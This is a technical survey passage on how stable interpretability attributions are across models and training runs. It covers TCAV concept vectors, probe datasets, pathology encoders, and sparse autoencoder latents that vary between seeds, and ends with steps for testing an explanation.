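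Disentanglement was also supposed to make the latents readable, so that a user could tell which concept an attribution score referred to. A saliency map can help show what a latent represents by measuring how much each pixel influences it. Crabbé and van der Schaar examined such maps for single latents of VAEs trained for disentanglement, both by eye and quantitatively. They report that the maps' interpretability seemed unrelated to how strongly the latents were disentangled.

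Locatello and colleagues proved that independence alone does not determine the latents, so two encoders with independent latents can produce different attribution maps. For an image of two independent Gaussian pixels with equal variance, one encoder could return the pixels themselves, and each latent's map would highlight one pixel. Another could return their sum and difference, which are also independent, and both maps would highlight both pixels equally. Even correct factors can have overlapping maps. For example, a shape's horizontal and vertical positions both depend on the pixels the shape occupies.

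The finding means that users cannot rely on stronger disentanglement to make the scored features easier to name. It does not measure how much the scores would change with another autoencoder, because it concerns how pixels determine a latent, while semantic Shapley values describe how latents determine the output of $f$.

### Concept activation vectors

Researchers can instead start from a concept they can name and look for it inside the model being explained. Been Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) introduced this approach in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find "striped" in a photo classifier, a researcher collects striped images and random images, runs them through the classifier and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV), $v$, is perpendicular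 to the boundary between the two sets and points towards the activations of the striped images.

Let $a(x)$ be the activations at that layer and $h_k$ the rest of the network, so that the output for class $k$ is $h_k(a(x))$. The sensitivity of this output to the concept is the slope along $v$. The TCAV score is the share of the images in the class, $X_k$, for which that slope is positive:

$$S_k(x) = \nabla h_k(a(x))\cdot v, \qquad \mathrm{TCAV}_k = \frac{|\{x\in X_k : S_k(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

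A TCAV score of 0.9 for "striped" and "zebra" means that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra output for 90% of zebra photographs. Unlike Shapley values, TCAV scores do not sum to the output, and a slight increase counts as much as a large one. Researchers compare the score with the scores of CAVs trained on random images to check whether it differs from chance.

The sign of the slope can depend on the layer's coordinates. Suppose the output is $a_1 - a_2$ and the CAV is $(1,2)$, so the slope is $1 - 2 = -1$. Dividing the first activation by 10 and having the next layer multiply it by 10 leaves every output unchanged, but the gradient becomes $(10,-1)$. The CAV, still perpendicular to the same boundary, becomes $(10,2)$. The slope is then $100 - 2 = 98$, and the TCAV score rises from 0 to 1.

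*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) also studies a simpler CAV, the average activation of the concept images minus that of the random images. This version avoids the problem because a difference between averages transforms the same way as a displacement from a baseline. In the example, $(1,2)$ becomes $(0.1,2)$, and the slope is still $1 - 2 = -1$.

### Changing the layer

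A network has many layers, and a researcher must choose one. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, asked whether CAVs from two layers can have the same effect on the model. Let $F$ be the part of the network that turns the earlier layer's activations $a$ into the later layer's. Two vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ are consistent if, for every input,

$$F(a + v_1) = F(a) + v_2.$$

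They prove that this is possible only if $F$ is a linear function plus a function that repeats with period $v_1$. Real networks are unlikely to have this form. For example, networks commonly replace negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to an activation of 1 then raises the result by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −2 leaves it at 0, so no single $v_2$ matches both cases.

In a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, concept activation vectors (CAVs) for "striped" from different layers were not consistent. Nicolson and colleagues then searched directly for the vector in the later layer that would best match the CAV from the earlier one, and still found a mismatch. The CAVs matched better than random vectors did.

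The TCAV scores could also conflict between layers. Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a dataset of artificial shapes, and trained a network on it to recognise solid red squares. According to the scores, the concept "cross" counted towards that class at one layer and against it at the next. The linear classifiers identified shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer, so the conflict was not due to a layer failing to represent them. In the ResNet-50, "striped" appeared to favour "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer but to have no effect at earlier ones.

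To find out how common such conflicts are, they counted how many layers gave a score above that of random CAVs and how many gave a lower one. Their consistency measure is 1 if all the layers fall on the same side and 0 if they divide evenly. It averaged 0.841 on Elements and 0.868 for 16 concepts and six classes in the ResNet-50. The layers divided evenly in 5.5% of cases on Elements and 2.1% in the ResNet-50. The measure was 0.5 or lower in 23% and 14% of cases, respectively. With four layers, a value that low means that they did not all fall on the same side.

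Changing the layer changes the latent space but not $f$. Both layers are part of $f$, unlike a separately trained autoencoder, so their scores describe different interventions on the same network and can both be correct. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that different layers represent different aspects of a concept, and recommend testing several layers. A statement that the model is sensitive to stripes is incomplete unless the layer is specified.

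### Changing the concept images

A researcher can also keep the same layer but change the probe dataset, which is the set of labelled images used to find the concept. The activation space stays the same, but the feature being scored is a new direction in it.

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) fitted CAVs for 32 concepts on each of two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, using one fixed network that recognises 365 kinds of scene. The vectors identified their concepts well. Their average AUC, the chance of ranking an image with the concept above one without it, was 92% on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. The highest of the five examples in the paper is 0.27, for "ceiling".

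We cannot infer from these similarities how much the TCAV scores would differ. If activations hardly vary in some direction, two classifiers can give that direction very different weights and still make nearly the same decisions. The comparison also lacks a control in which the two vectors come from different halves of one dataset, so the 0.08 includes an unknown amount of estimation noise.

The same paper tested NetDissect, which labels individual neurons instead of fitting vectors. It gives each neuron the concept whose labelled regions overlap most with the places where the neuron is highly active. Although the neurons were unchanged, 69 of the 123 with a strong match in both datasets received very different labels, according to the paper's appendix (the main text gives 60). One neuron was labelled "pool table" on ADE20k and "horse" on Pascal. Only seven of the 69 passed the threshold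 for both of their labels, so neurons that respond to both concepts probably account for few of the differences.

Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute the differences to the images. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom images often show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the training data of the model being explained. As a check, they retrained only the network's last layer to reproduce its original predictions on each probe dataset. The retrained network matched 75.7% of those predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal, so ADE20k resembled the training data more closely, but still only loosely.

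Researchers can also change the probe images deliberately to ask a different question. Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs on images with stripes only on the left or only on the right. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the left-hand vector had a high TCAV score and the right-hand one often scored no better than chance, which fits the definition of the class.

At other times the vector represents more than its label. In a version of Elements where only triangles could be red, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" pointed in partly similar directions. "Red" then received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour did not define that class. Nicolson and colleagues argue that the network probably did not use colour, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images containing striped triangles. Red could still have made a small contribution, since a network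 can classify every striped triangle correctly but do so with higher confidence when the triangle is red.

A CAV also depends on the images used as examples without the concept. For a melanoma classifier, CAVs for medical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate when Nicolson and colleagues used random skin images as these examples. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when they used images that experts had marked as lacking the feature. Irregular streaks, for example, were then contrasted with no streaks rather than with a typical image.

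### Changing the random examples

Even with the layer and concept images fixed, a CAV depends on which random images the researcher draws. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that, under mild conditions, the CAV approaches a fixed vector as the number of random examples $N$ grows, and its variance falls in proportion to $1/N$. Their experiments on images, tables, text and image-text models, with $N$ from 10 to 300, agreed with this.

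This variation is estimation noise, because every draw comes from the same pool and estimates the same vector. But the proof holds the concept images fixed, and adding random images would not remove the vector's dependence on them. Broden, the collection many researchers take their concept images from, has about 50 examples per concept on average.

Unlike the variance of the vectors, the variance of the TCAV scores soon stopped falling as $N$ grew in most settings. Wenkmann and Garreau explain this by borderline inputs, whose slope along the limiting vector is zero or close to it. Suppose 60% of zebra photographs always have a positive slope, 20% always have a negative one, and the remaining 20% have gradients perpendicular to the limiting vector. The signs for the last group depend entirely on the error in the estimated vector. More random examples shrink the error, but positive and negative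 signs remain equally likely. If these signs all flip together, the TCAV score is 0.6 in half the runs and 0.8 in the other half, however large $N$ is.

Averaging the scores from several independent draws reduces this variation. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.1 for one run and 0.02 for the average of 25. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend many runs with a modest $N$ for stable scores, and one run with a large $N$ for a stable vector. Averaging cannot correct for misleading concept images, because every run uses the same ones.

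### Three pathology encoders with similar accuracy

Pathologists diagnose many cancers by examining stained tissue under a microscope. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOPE, a method for explaining networks that classify slides of this tissue. An image-text encoder, which places pictures and phrases in the same latent space, turns each small tile of a slide into a vector. The classifier computes $z$, a weighted average of the tile vectors, and applies a linear rule with weights $w$ to it.

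SCOPE then describes $z$ with a bank of 989 phrases such as "signet ring cell". If the columns of $C$ are the vectors for the phrases, it finds non-negative amounts $u$ that minimise

$$\lVert Cu - z\rVert^2 + 2\lambda\lVert u\rVert_1,$$

after centring and rescaling $z$ and the phrase vectors. The penalty $\lambda$ leaves about 25 phrases in use per slide. Phrase $k$ contributes $u_k\,(c_k^{\top}w)$ to the classifier's output, where $c_k$ is its column of $C$. The contributions add up to the output only after including a constant and a residual for whatever the phrases fail to capture.

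A language model summarises the largest contributions for each class in a few sentences, and a second call to the model compares the summary with a pathologist-reviewed description from the medical literature. The comparison gives an F1 score, which is 1 if the summary contains every expected feature and nothing else. Random phrases scored 0.09 on average over 11 classes.

Lazard and colleagues tried three encoders. The classifiers all had an AUC above 0.86, but the explanations scored 0.50 with PathGen-CLIP-L, 0.27 with MUSK and 0.22 with CONCH. Rerunning only the two language-model steps gave a standard deviation of about 0.09 for a single class. PathGen-CLIP-L's lead, averaged over the whole benchmark, is too large for that noise to explain.

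The classifiers take the encoder's vectors as input, and Lazard and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each encoder, so the explained model changed along with the encoder. The comparison therefore cannot show that the explanation of one classifier depends on the encoder. It does show that good classification does not guarantee a good explanation, and that someone choosing an encoder by AUROC alone could choose one that gives poor explanations.

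The difference may have arisen because the classifiers relied on different features of the tissue, or because they used the same features but MUSK and CONCH placed the phrases less accurately in relation to the pictures. Lazard and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation, and suggest that PathGen-CLIP-L benefited from training captions with more detail about tissue structure. The F1 score cannot distinguish between the two possibilities, because it measures agreement with the medical literature. A classifier that relied on a staining artefact would score badly even if SCOPE described it perfectly.

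The same paper also contains a true replacement, because SCOPE can re-explain a trained classifier with a different bank of phrases. The average F1 was 0.26 with 97 phrases, 0.48 with 423, and 0.50 with both 989 and 3,346. Adding expected phrases that were missing from the 989 raised it to 0.55. F1 rose most, from 0.50 to 0.72, for a liver cancer whose description had seven missing phrases. The classifier did not change, so the lower score reflected the available phrases and not what the classifier had learned. The individual explanations may still have differed between 989 and 3,346 phrases, even though the averages were equal.

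## Attributions to sparse autoencoder latents across training runs

SAEs allow a cleaner test than the pathology encoders did, because researchers can retrain an SAE with a new seed without changing the language or vision model whose activations it encodes.

### Scores for latents and for the reconstruction error

An SAE splits an activation vector $a$ into a sum:

$$a = b + \sum_i z_i d_i + \varepsilon.$$

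Here $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$, $d_i$ is its decoder direction, $b$ is a fixed bias and $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) keeps $\varepsilon$ as a separate term that can receive attribution, so the terms add up to the original activation and the model's output is unchanged. Semantic Shapley values, by contrast, explain the output for a reconstructed image.

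The indirect effect of a latent is the change in a chosen output $m$ when someone sets the latent to another value $z'_i$ and lets the model run on. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which computes this effect for every latent and keeps those above a threshold. Measuring the effects exactly takes one run of the model per latent. A first-order approximation, attribution patching, estimates them all from two forward passes and one backward pass:

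$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_i = (z'_i - z_i)\; d_i^{\top}\nabla_a m.$$

With $z'_i = 0$, this is gradient times displacement with the sign reversed. In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), the approximation was accurate for both latents and error terms except near the start of the network.

Retraining can shift attribution between the latents and the error term. Suppose the gradient is $(2,1)$, the activation is $(3,1)$ and the bias is zero. One SAE has a latent along $(1,0)$ with a value of 3, which leaves an error of $(0,1)$, so the latent scores 6 and the error scores 1. Another SAE has a latent along $(3,1)$ that scores 7 and leaves no error. The scores sum to 7 in both cases, but only the first SAE leaves part of that total unexplained.

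*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating latents with high first-order scores as a shortlist to check by ablation (removing each latent and measuring the result). The shortlist is fairly good, since in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* the latents with the highest attributions had larger average ablation effects on new prompts than latents chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients.

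An attribution graph extends the calculation to two SAEs at different layers. It asks how much each latent of the earlier SAE influences each latent of the later one. If $D$ holds the earlier SAE's decoder directions, $E$ holds the later SAE's encoder directions and $J$ is the Jacobian of the layers between them, the graph is the matrix

$$W = EJD.$$

For example, if an earlier latent's direction becomes $(2,1)$ after passing through $J$, and a later latent's encoder direction is $(1,-1)$, the entry is their dot product, $2 - 1 = 1$. Raising the earlier latent by 1 then raises the later latent's encoder score by about 1. Retraining either SAE can change the entry.

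*SCALAR* (2025) uses integrated gradients with a baseline of zero and combines the scores over 576 sampled activations. A second random sample gave virtually identical scores, which rules out sampling noise as a large source of disagreement in this method. Both samples used the same SAEs, so the comparison doesn't test whether the scores hold across training runs.

The final graph also depends on the threshold the researcher chooses. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) explains that a latent stays in the circuit only if its effect exceeds this threshold. A small change in score can therefore remove a latent that was just above it.

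### How many latents recur

Comparing scores first requires checking whether a new SAE has the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched the latents of two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

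Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on a middle layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens of text in the same order, and only their initial weights differed. SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

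The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose gave the SAEs more latents or let more of them be active at once, and rose with longer training. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Between SAEs trained from two seeds, 91.8% of latents matched at a size of 512 latents, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. The number of matched latents still grew, from 470 to 17,856. The largest SAEs also had twice as many active latents as the smaller ones, which may account for part of the drop in the percentage.

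These percentages also depend on how a match is defined. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports one measure that requires the encoder and decoder pairings to agree and another that requires only a similar decoder direction somewhere in the other SAE. Most of the later studies use a version of the looser measure, so their figures are not directly comparable with the 30% and 42%.

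A latent can have a clear description and still not recur in another training run. One latent in Paulo and Belrose's first SAE responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A language model's description of it predicted where it would be active with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The latent matched to it in the second SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an even stronger reason for caution, which is that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

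### Unstable latents in a shared subspace

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent recurred across runs. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and used a TopK rule, which keeps the 64 latents with the largest positive encoder scores and sets the rest to zero. The researchers call a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a similar decoder direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. They found that 52% of latents were stable, 10% were unstable, and the remaining 38% fell between these thresholds.

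They then switched off random groups of latents and measured how much the SAE's reconstruction and the language model's predictions worsened. They switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents are active less often, but switching off the unstable ones still did much less harm to both. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%.

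The leading directions spanned by the unstable latents in one run accurately approximated the unstable latents in another, so these latents were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that the runs often find the same region of activation space and divide it differently. To test whether this could happen, they made synthetic data in 32 dimensions from 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but directions in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

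In GPT-2, the shared region is much larger than a plane. Unstable latents had an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768 (59% to 65%), compared with about 80% of the total for stable latents. Two random subspaces of that size would also overlap substantially, so agreement between the leading directions is better evidence of a shared region than overlap between the whole subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that the synthetic test does not prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

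If two SAEs divide the same region differently, a group's total attribution could stay the same even when individual scores change, as it does when a change of coordinates mixes latents only within the group. Suppose the unstable latents contribute the vector $(3,3)$, the gradient is $(2,1)$ and the baseline is zero. An SAE with latents along the two axes gives scores of 6 and 3, and one with a single latent along the diagonal gives 9. The totals agree because the unstable latents add up to the same vector in both runs. Gerasimov and colleagues did not compare these sums, and spanning the same subspace does not guarantee that they match, since the stable latents in another run might supply part of $(3,3)$ and leave less for the unstable ones.

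The share of unstable latents also depends on the type of SAE. An SAE with a ReLU encoder and a penalty on the size of the latents had only 0.3% unstable latents, with about the same number active as in the TopK SAE. But it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. Longer training reduced instability only up to a point, and about 8% of TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of those latents recurred, although some of their descriptions still scored highly.

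### A dominant direction in the activations

Delisle and Tan (2026) report in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that the latents that seem most important can be the least likely to recur across training runs. They measured a latent's importance by inserting the SAE's reconstruction into the language model, setting the latent to zero and recording how much the model's predictions worsened. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, only 5% to 11% of the 50 most important latents had a counterpart with a similar decoder direction in another run, compared with 47% to 63% of all latents in the same SAEs.

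They trace this to a few extremely large activation values, which can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. A TopK SAE can describe that direction in many ways. Let $v$ be the dominant direction and $u$ a direction at right angles to it. A signal of size $c$ along $v$ can come from one latent or from two:

$$c\,v = \frac{c}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{v+u}{\sqrt2} + \frac{c}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{v-u}{\sqrt2}.$$

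In the two-latent version, the parts along $u$ cancel. Both versions are exact, and the SAE has 64 latents, which is more than enough to include the extra one.

The choice can greatly change the attributions. Suppose $c = 2$ and the model's output has a slope of 0.1 along $v$ and 10 along $u$. The single latent scores 0.2, while the two latents score 10.1 and −9.9, which also add up to 0.2. Someone who saw only the two-latent explanation would report two strong and opposite influences, although the activation has no component along $u$.

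The same cancellation can make a latent look important in an ablation, because removing one latent of the pair leaves the other's $u$ part uncancelled. Delisle and Tan tested this in four models by removing only the part of each important latent that lay outside the dominant direction, which reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage from removing the whole latent. Much of the measured importance therefore came from how the SAE divided up the activation.

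The proposed remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. Across the affected models, this raised sharing among the top 50 latents from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%. Existing SAEs don't need retraining if latents that point partly along the dominant direction are left out of the ranking. This excluded at most 4% of latents and raised sharing among the new top 50 to between 77.5% and 96%. In GPT-2, the average ablation effect of the new top 50 was about a seventh of that of the old top 50.

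Penalising large latent values also increased sharing, because the values in the two-latent version add up to $\sqrt2\,c$, compared with $c$ for the single latent. With the strongest penalty tested on GPT-2, sharing among the top 50 latents rose from 6% to 95%, while the reconstruction error hardly changed.

Only 44% to 68% of all latents recurred with or without the dominant direction, so it does not explain the instability of the SAE as a whole. Removing it changes which latents rank highest. In the two Gemma models, where the direction was less dominant, 87% and 92% of the top 50 latents already recurred before it was removed.

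The result also depends on the baseline. Instead of setting a latent to zero, Delisle and Tan tried replacing its value with one drawn from other occasions when it was active. In GPT-2, 83% of the top 50 then recurred without their remedy. In Pythia-1.4B, only 27.5% recurred without the remedy and 95.5% with it. The zero baseline therefore causes much of the problem in GPT-2, but not in every model.

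### Carrying an ablation to another SAE

Two latents with similar directions can have different effects, because they may add the same vector to the activations for different parts of an image. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) therefore removed a latent and, separately, its match in another SAE, and compared the effects on a vision model's output.

The models were DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn an image into one vector for each small patch. For each combination of model, layer and SAE size, Li trained five SAEs on the same images with different seeds. He sampled 128 latents from each and used the Hungarian algorithm on decoder cosines to find their matches in the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs. Removing a latent meant subtracting its contribution from every patch at that layer and running the later layers as usual. If $\delta$ is the resulting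 change in the output and $\delta'$ the change from removing the match, the output error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\lVert\delta' - \delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2},$$

summed over 500 images that trained none of the SAEs. A pair passes the output test if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. A match that changed the output in the same direction but by half as much would just pass.

The table calls a match strong if both its encoder and decoder cosines exceed 0.7.

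| Model and layer | Latents per SAE | Strong matches, of 2,560 | Pairs that pass | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 512 | 304 | 12% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,301 | 1,038 | 41% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,338 | 1,057 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 2,016 | 1,790 | 70% |

The second row comes from the setting in which Li developed the test, so he left it out of his formal comparisons. It matters here because it is the only DINOv2 result at layer 11 with the same number of latents as layer 6. The share of pairs that passed rose from 12% at layer 6 to 41% at layer 11, and reached 70% only with half as many latents.

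Depth may not be the cause of the rise. An edit at layer 6 passes through six later blocks and an edit at layer 11 through only one, so small differences have more opportunity to grow from layer 6. But the SAEs at layer 6 averaged 552 active latents per patch, compared with 76 for the smaller SAEs at layer 11, and in Paulo and Belrose's experiments latents recurred less often when more were active. A fifth of the matches at layer 6 were strong, compared with half at layer 11 for SAEs of the same size, so much of the difference was present before any later layer ran.

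Pairs hardly ever passed by chance. When Li paired latents with other latents' matches, none of the 4,608 pairs passed. When the second SAE's decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed. At layer 11, the bound affected the results more than the choice of images. For the smaller SAEs, the pass rate was 61% with a bound of 0.1 and 75% with a bound of 0.5, while using 500 new images barely changed the number of passes.

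To support an explanation meant to hold for any seed, a latent must pass with its matches in all four other SAEs. Only 50 of the 640 sampled latents at layer 6 did, compared with 368 for the smaller SAEs at layer 11.

### How well cosine similarity predicts the effect

Almost every pair that passed was a strong match, but many strong matches failed, including 208 of the 512 at layer 6. Li's formula for the error at the edited layer, before the later layers run, shows why:

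$$\epsilon_{\text{layer}} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity between the two latents' values across all patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall sizes. The usual comparison of decoder directions measures only $c$.

The formula also shows that a decoder cosine of 0.7 is too low a standard for this purpose. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the error is smallest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - c^2\rho^2$. Even if the two latents are active on exactly the same patches, so that $\rho = 1$, a decoder cosine of 0.7 leaves an error of at least 0.51. An error below 0.25 requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. For many latents that other studies count as shared, ablating one would therefore not reproduce the effect of ablating the other at the layer itself.

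Cosines can still predict the outcome if the thresholds are strict enough. Li fitted thresholds of 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder in the development setting, and these mispredicted 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in the other three settings. A rule based on the error at the edited layer mispredicted only 23 to 34, although Li added it after seeing the main results. This rule also made fewer wrong predictions than the cosines on new images and on a second sample of latents.

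Neither rule can fully replace the output test. One pair, tested on images not used to select it, had an error of 0.178 at the edited layer but 0.451 at the output, because the later layers amplified a small difference.

Li also tested whether several latents in the second SAE could together replace a latent from the first that had no good match. He fitted a weighted sum of all the second SAE's latents to the first latent's contribution. At most 11 of these fitted replacements passed among the 2,048 weak matches at layer 6, and the same was true in the other two main settings. This limits what one can infer from reproducible subspaces. The second SAE may have directions that span the same region, but its latents are active on different patches, so no fixed mixture of them reproduces the original latent. Gerasimov and colleagues studied a language model with a different type of SAE, so the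 two findings do not contradict each other.

Labels are also a poor check on whether latents from two SAEs match. Li labelled latents by the kind of object they responded to, although more than nine in ten received no label. Of the 30 labelled pairs that failed the output test, 29 had the same label in both SAEs. Two latents can therefore both respond to dogs but affect the model differently when removed.

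Two matched latents can pass the test and still affect an individual output differently. Suppose removing a latent changes two outputs by $(10, 1)$, and removing its match changes them by $(10, -1)$. The error is $4/101$, or about 0.04, so the pair passes easily. But the latent lowers the second output in one run and its match raises it in the other, so the two runs would give opposite explanations of that output. When Li measured only the vector that summarises each image, the shares that passed were similar, at 13% to 69%, but that vector still combines many outputs.

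### Attribution graphs and the selection cutoff

TopK SAEs create a further difficulty for attribution graphs because they set a latent to zero if its encoder score is below the $k$th largest, however close it is to that cutoff. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, calls a latent's distance from being selected or dropped its margin.

Suppose an SAE keeps only the two latents with the highest scores, and three latents score 5, 3 and 2.9. An edit at an earlier layer lowers the second score by 0.1 and raises the third by 0.1. The second latent's value falls from 3 to 0, and the third's rises from 0 to 3. A standard attribution graph considers only the latents that were active before the edit, so it predicts that the second falls by 0.1 and that nothing else changes.

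In five public pairs of SAEs for small Pythia models, removing one latent at the earlier layer changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. When that happened, the latents that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the later SAE's values. They accounted for only 5% in a comparable pair of ReLU SAEs, whose latents fade gradually to zero.

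Li's corrected graph, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every latent's score and then reapplies the TopK rule. On one Pythia-70M pair, the correction reduced the median error in the predicted values from 0.739 to 0.121, where predicting no change would give 1. The margin graph is exact if the layer between the SAEs responds linearly to the edit.

But the corrected graph, which predicted the latents better, predicted the model's behavior worse. Li fed each graph's predicted values back into the network and measured the network's preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. The average error was 0.146 for the standard graph, 0.285 for the corrected one, and 0.237 for a prediction of no change. When one latent replaces another, the SAE's reconstruction jumps even though the model's activation has moved only slightly. The reconstruction error jumps in the opposite direction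 and cancels most of the difference, but Li held that error fixed. The large changes among the latents therefore came partly from the SAE rather than the model, like the cancelling pairs that Delisle and Tan found. An explanation that includes the error term but treats it as constant would miss the cancellation.

### Comparing attribution graphs between seeds

Li also compared graphs from different seeds, using his own SAEs for Pythia-70M with 16,384 latents, 32 of them active at a time. Instead of pairing latents one to one, he wrote each direction in run $A$ as a combination of a few directions in run $B$. Let $M$ hold the weights for the decoder directions and $N$ those for the encoder directions. If the combinations are exact, substituting them into the formula for the graph gives

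$$W_A = N W_B M.$$

One run's graph can then be derived from the other's. A score of 1 means an exact reconstruction, and an empty graph would score 0. These combinations scored 0.57 on average for the whole graph, compared with 0.22 for one-to-one matching. Only a fifth of the decoder directions had a single good counterpart.

When Li used every latent in run $B$, the score for the part of run $A$'s graph that connects its active latents was 0.85. It fell to 0.47 when he used only the latents active in run $B$. Much of the information was in run $B$'s SAE, but on inactive latents, which a standard graph leaves out. The loss was almost as large for SAEs that started from the same weights but were trained on the data in a different order, so a different initialisation is not the only cause.

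Li attributes most of the loss to latents just below the cutoff. Adding back the tenth of inactive latents nearest the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, whereas adding back a random tenth recovered 11%. This shows that latents nearer the cutoff matter more, but a tenth of the inactive latents is about 1,600, compared with 32 active ones. A graph that included them all would agree better between seeds but would be far too large to read. Li did not test whether the margin graph agrees better between seeds than the standard one.

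### Whether unstable latents matter

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents have little effect, but they measured the average effect of switching off random groups of latents over a large body of text. An explanation concerns one output and lists the latents active at that moment, so the finding may not mean that explanations can ignore unstable latents.

Their figures give a rough idea of how often the problem would arise. Each SAE had about 1,600 unstable latents, each active on 0.18% of tokens on average, so about three of the 64 latents active on a typical token would be unstable. About 38 more would be stable, and the other 23 or so would be latents that recur in some runs but not others. An explanation that listed every active latent would therefore usually include several that another seed would not reproduce.

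A small average can also hide a large effect in particular cases. If a latent is active on 0.2% of tokens and changes an output by 5 whenever it is active, its average effect is only 0.01, but it may be the main reason given in an explanation of one of those outputs. The unstable latents in GPT-2 tended to respond to particular substrings and punctuation marks, which seldom matter but could decide the output for a prompt that depends on spelling.

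Delisle and Tan's results suggest that the exceptions are concentrated among the latents people examine first when explaining a model. Over all latents, they found that more important latents were slightly more likely to recur, which fits the average reported by Gerasimov and colleagues. The pattern reversed only near the top of the ranking. The latents responsible made up about 1% of the SAE, so a random group would contain hardly any of them, but they could make up nearly all of the ten highest-scoring latents.

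A high score on an unstable latent may provide little information about the model. When the score comes from two latents that nearly cancel, as in the example with 10.1 and −9.9, the model has no corresponding pair of influences. In other cases, a rare latent captures a real effect in the model, but how that effect is divided into latents depends on the SAE. Readers cannot distinguish these cases from the score alone.

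Broader claims may hold up better across training runs. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks trained to solve physics equations. Different SAEs for the same network found directions that matched poorly, with an average cosine of about 0.35, but a summary measure of how causal effects were localised was stable across networks trained from different seeds. The paper concludes that the localisation is a property of the networks, not of a particular SAE. Agreement between networks is only indirect evidence for this. A direct test would recompute the measure for a single network using each of its SAEs.

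## How to test whether an explanation survives a replacement

Few of the experiments described so far kept the explained model fixed, replaced only the encoder or sampler, and compared the scores case by case. Such a test takes seven steps:

1. State the claim, the reading of validity it requires, and the result that would count against it.
2. Fix the explained model $f$, the attribution rule, the cases and the baseline.
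3. Choose several replacements of similar reconstruction quality, and set aside the cases whose output changes.
4. Map the explanations into a shared set of features.
5. Measure how well they agree.
6. Compare that agreement with controls.
7. Edit the inputs, and check whether each explanation predicts the change in output.

### The claim and the fixed parts

The right choice among the five readings of validity depends on how people will use the explanation. A bank that lists two main reasons in each refusal letter needs the same two reasons from every encoder. An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses savings needs the score for savings to stay near zero, and can ignore the order of the other features. The same data could pass one test and fail the other, so the tester should choose the reading and the tolerance before seeing any scores.

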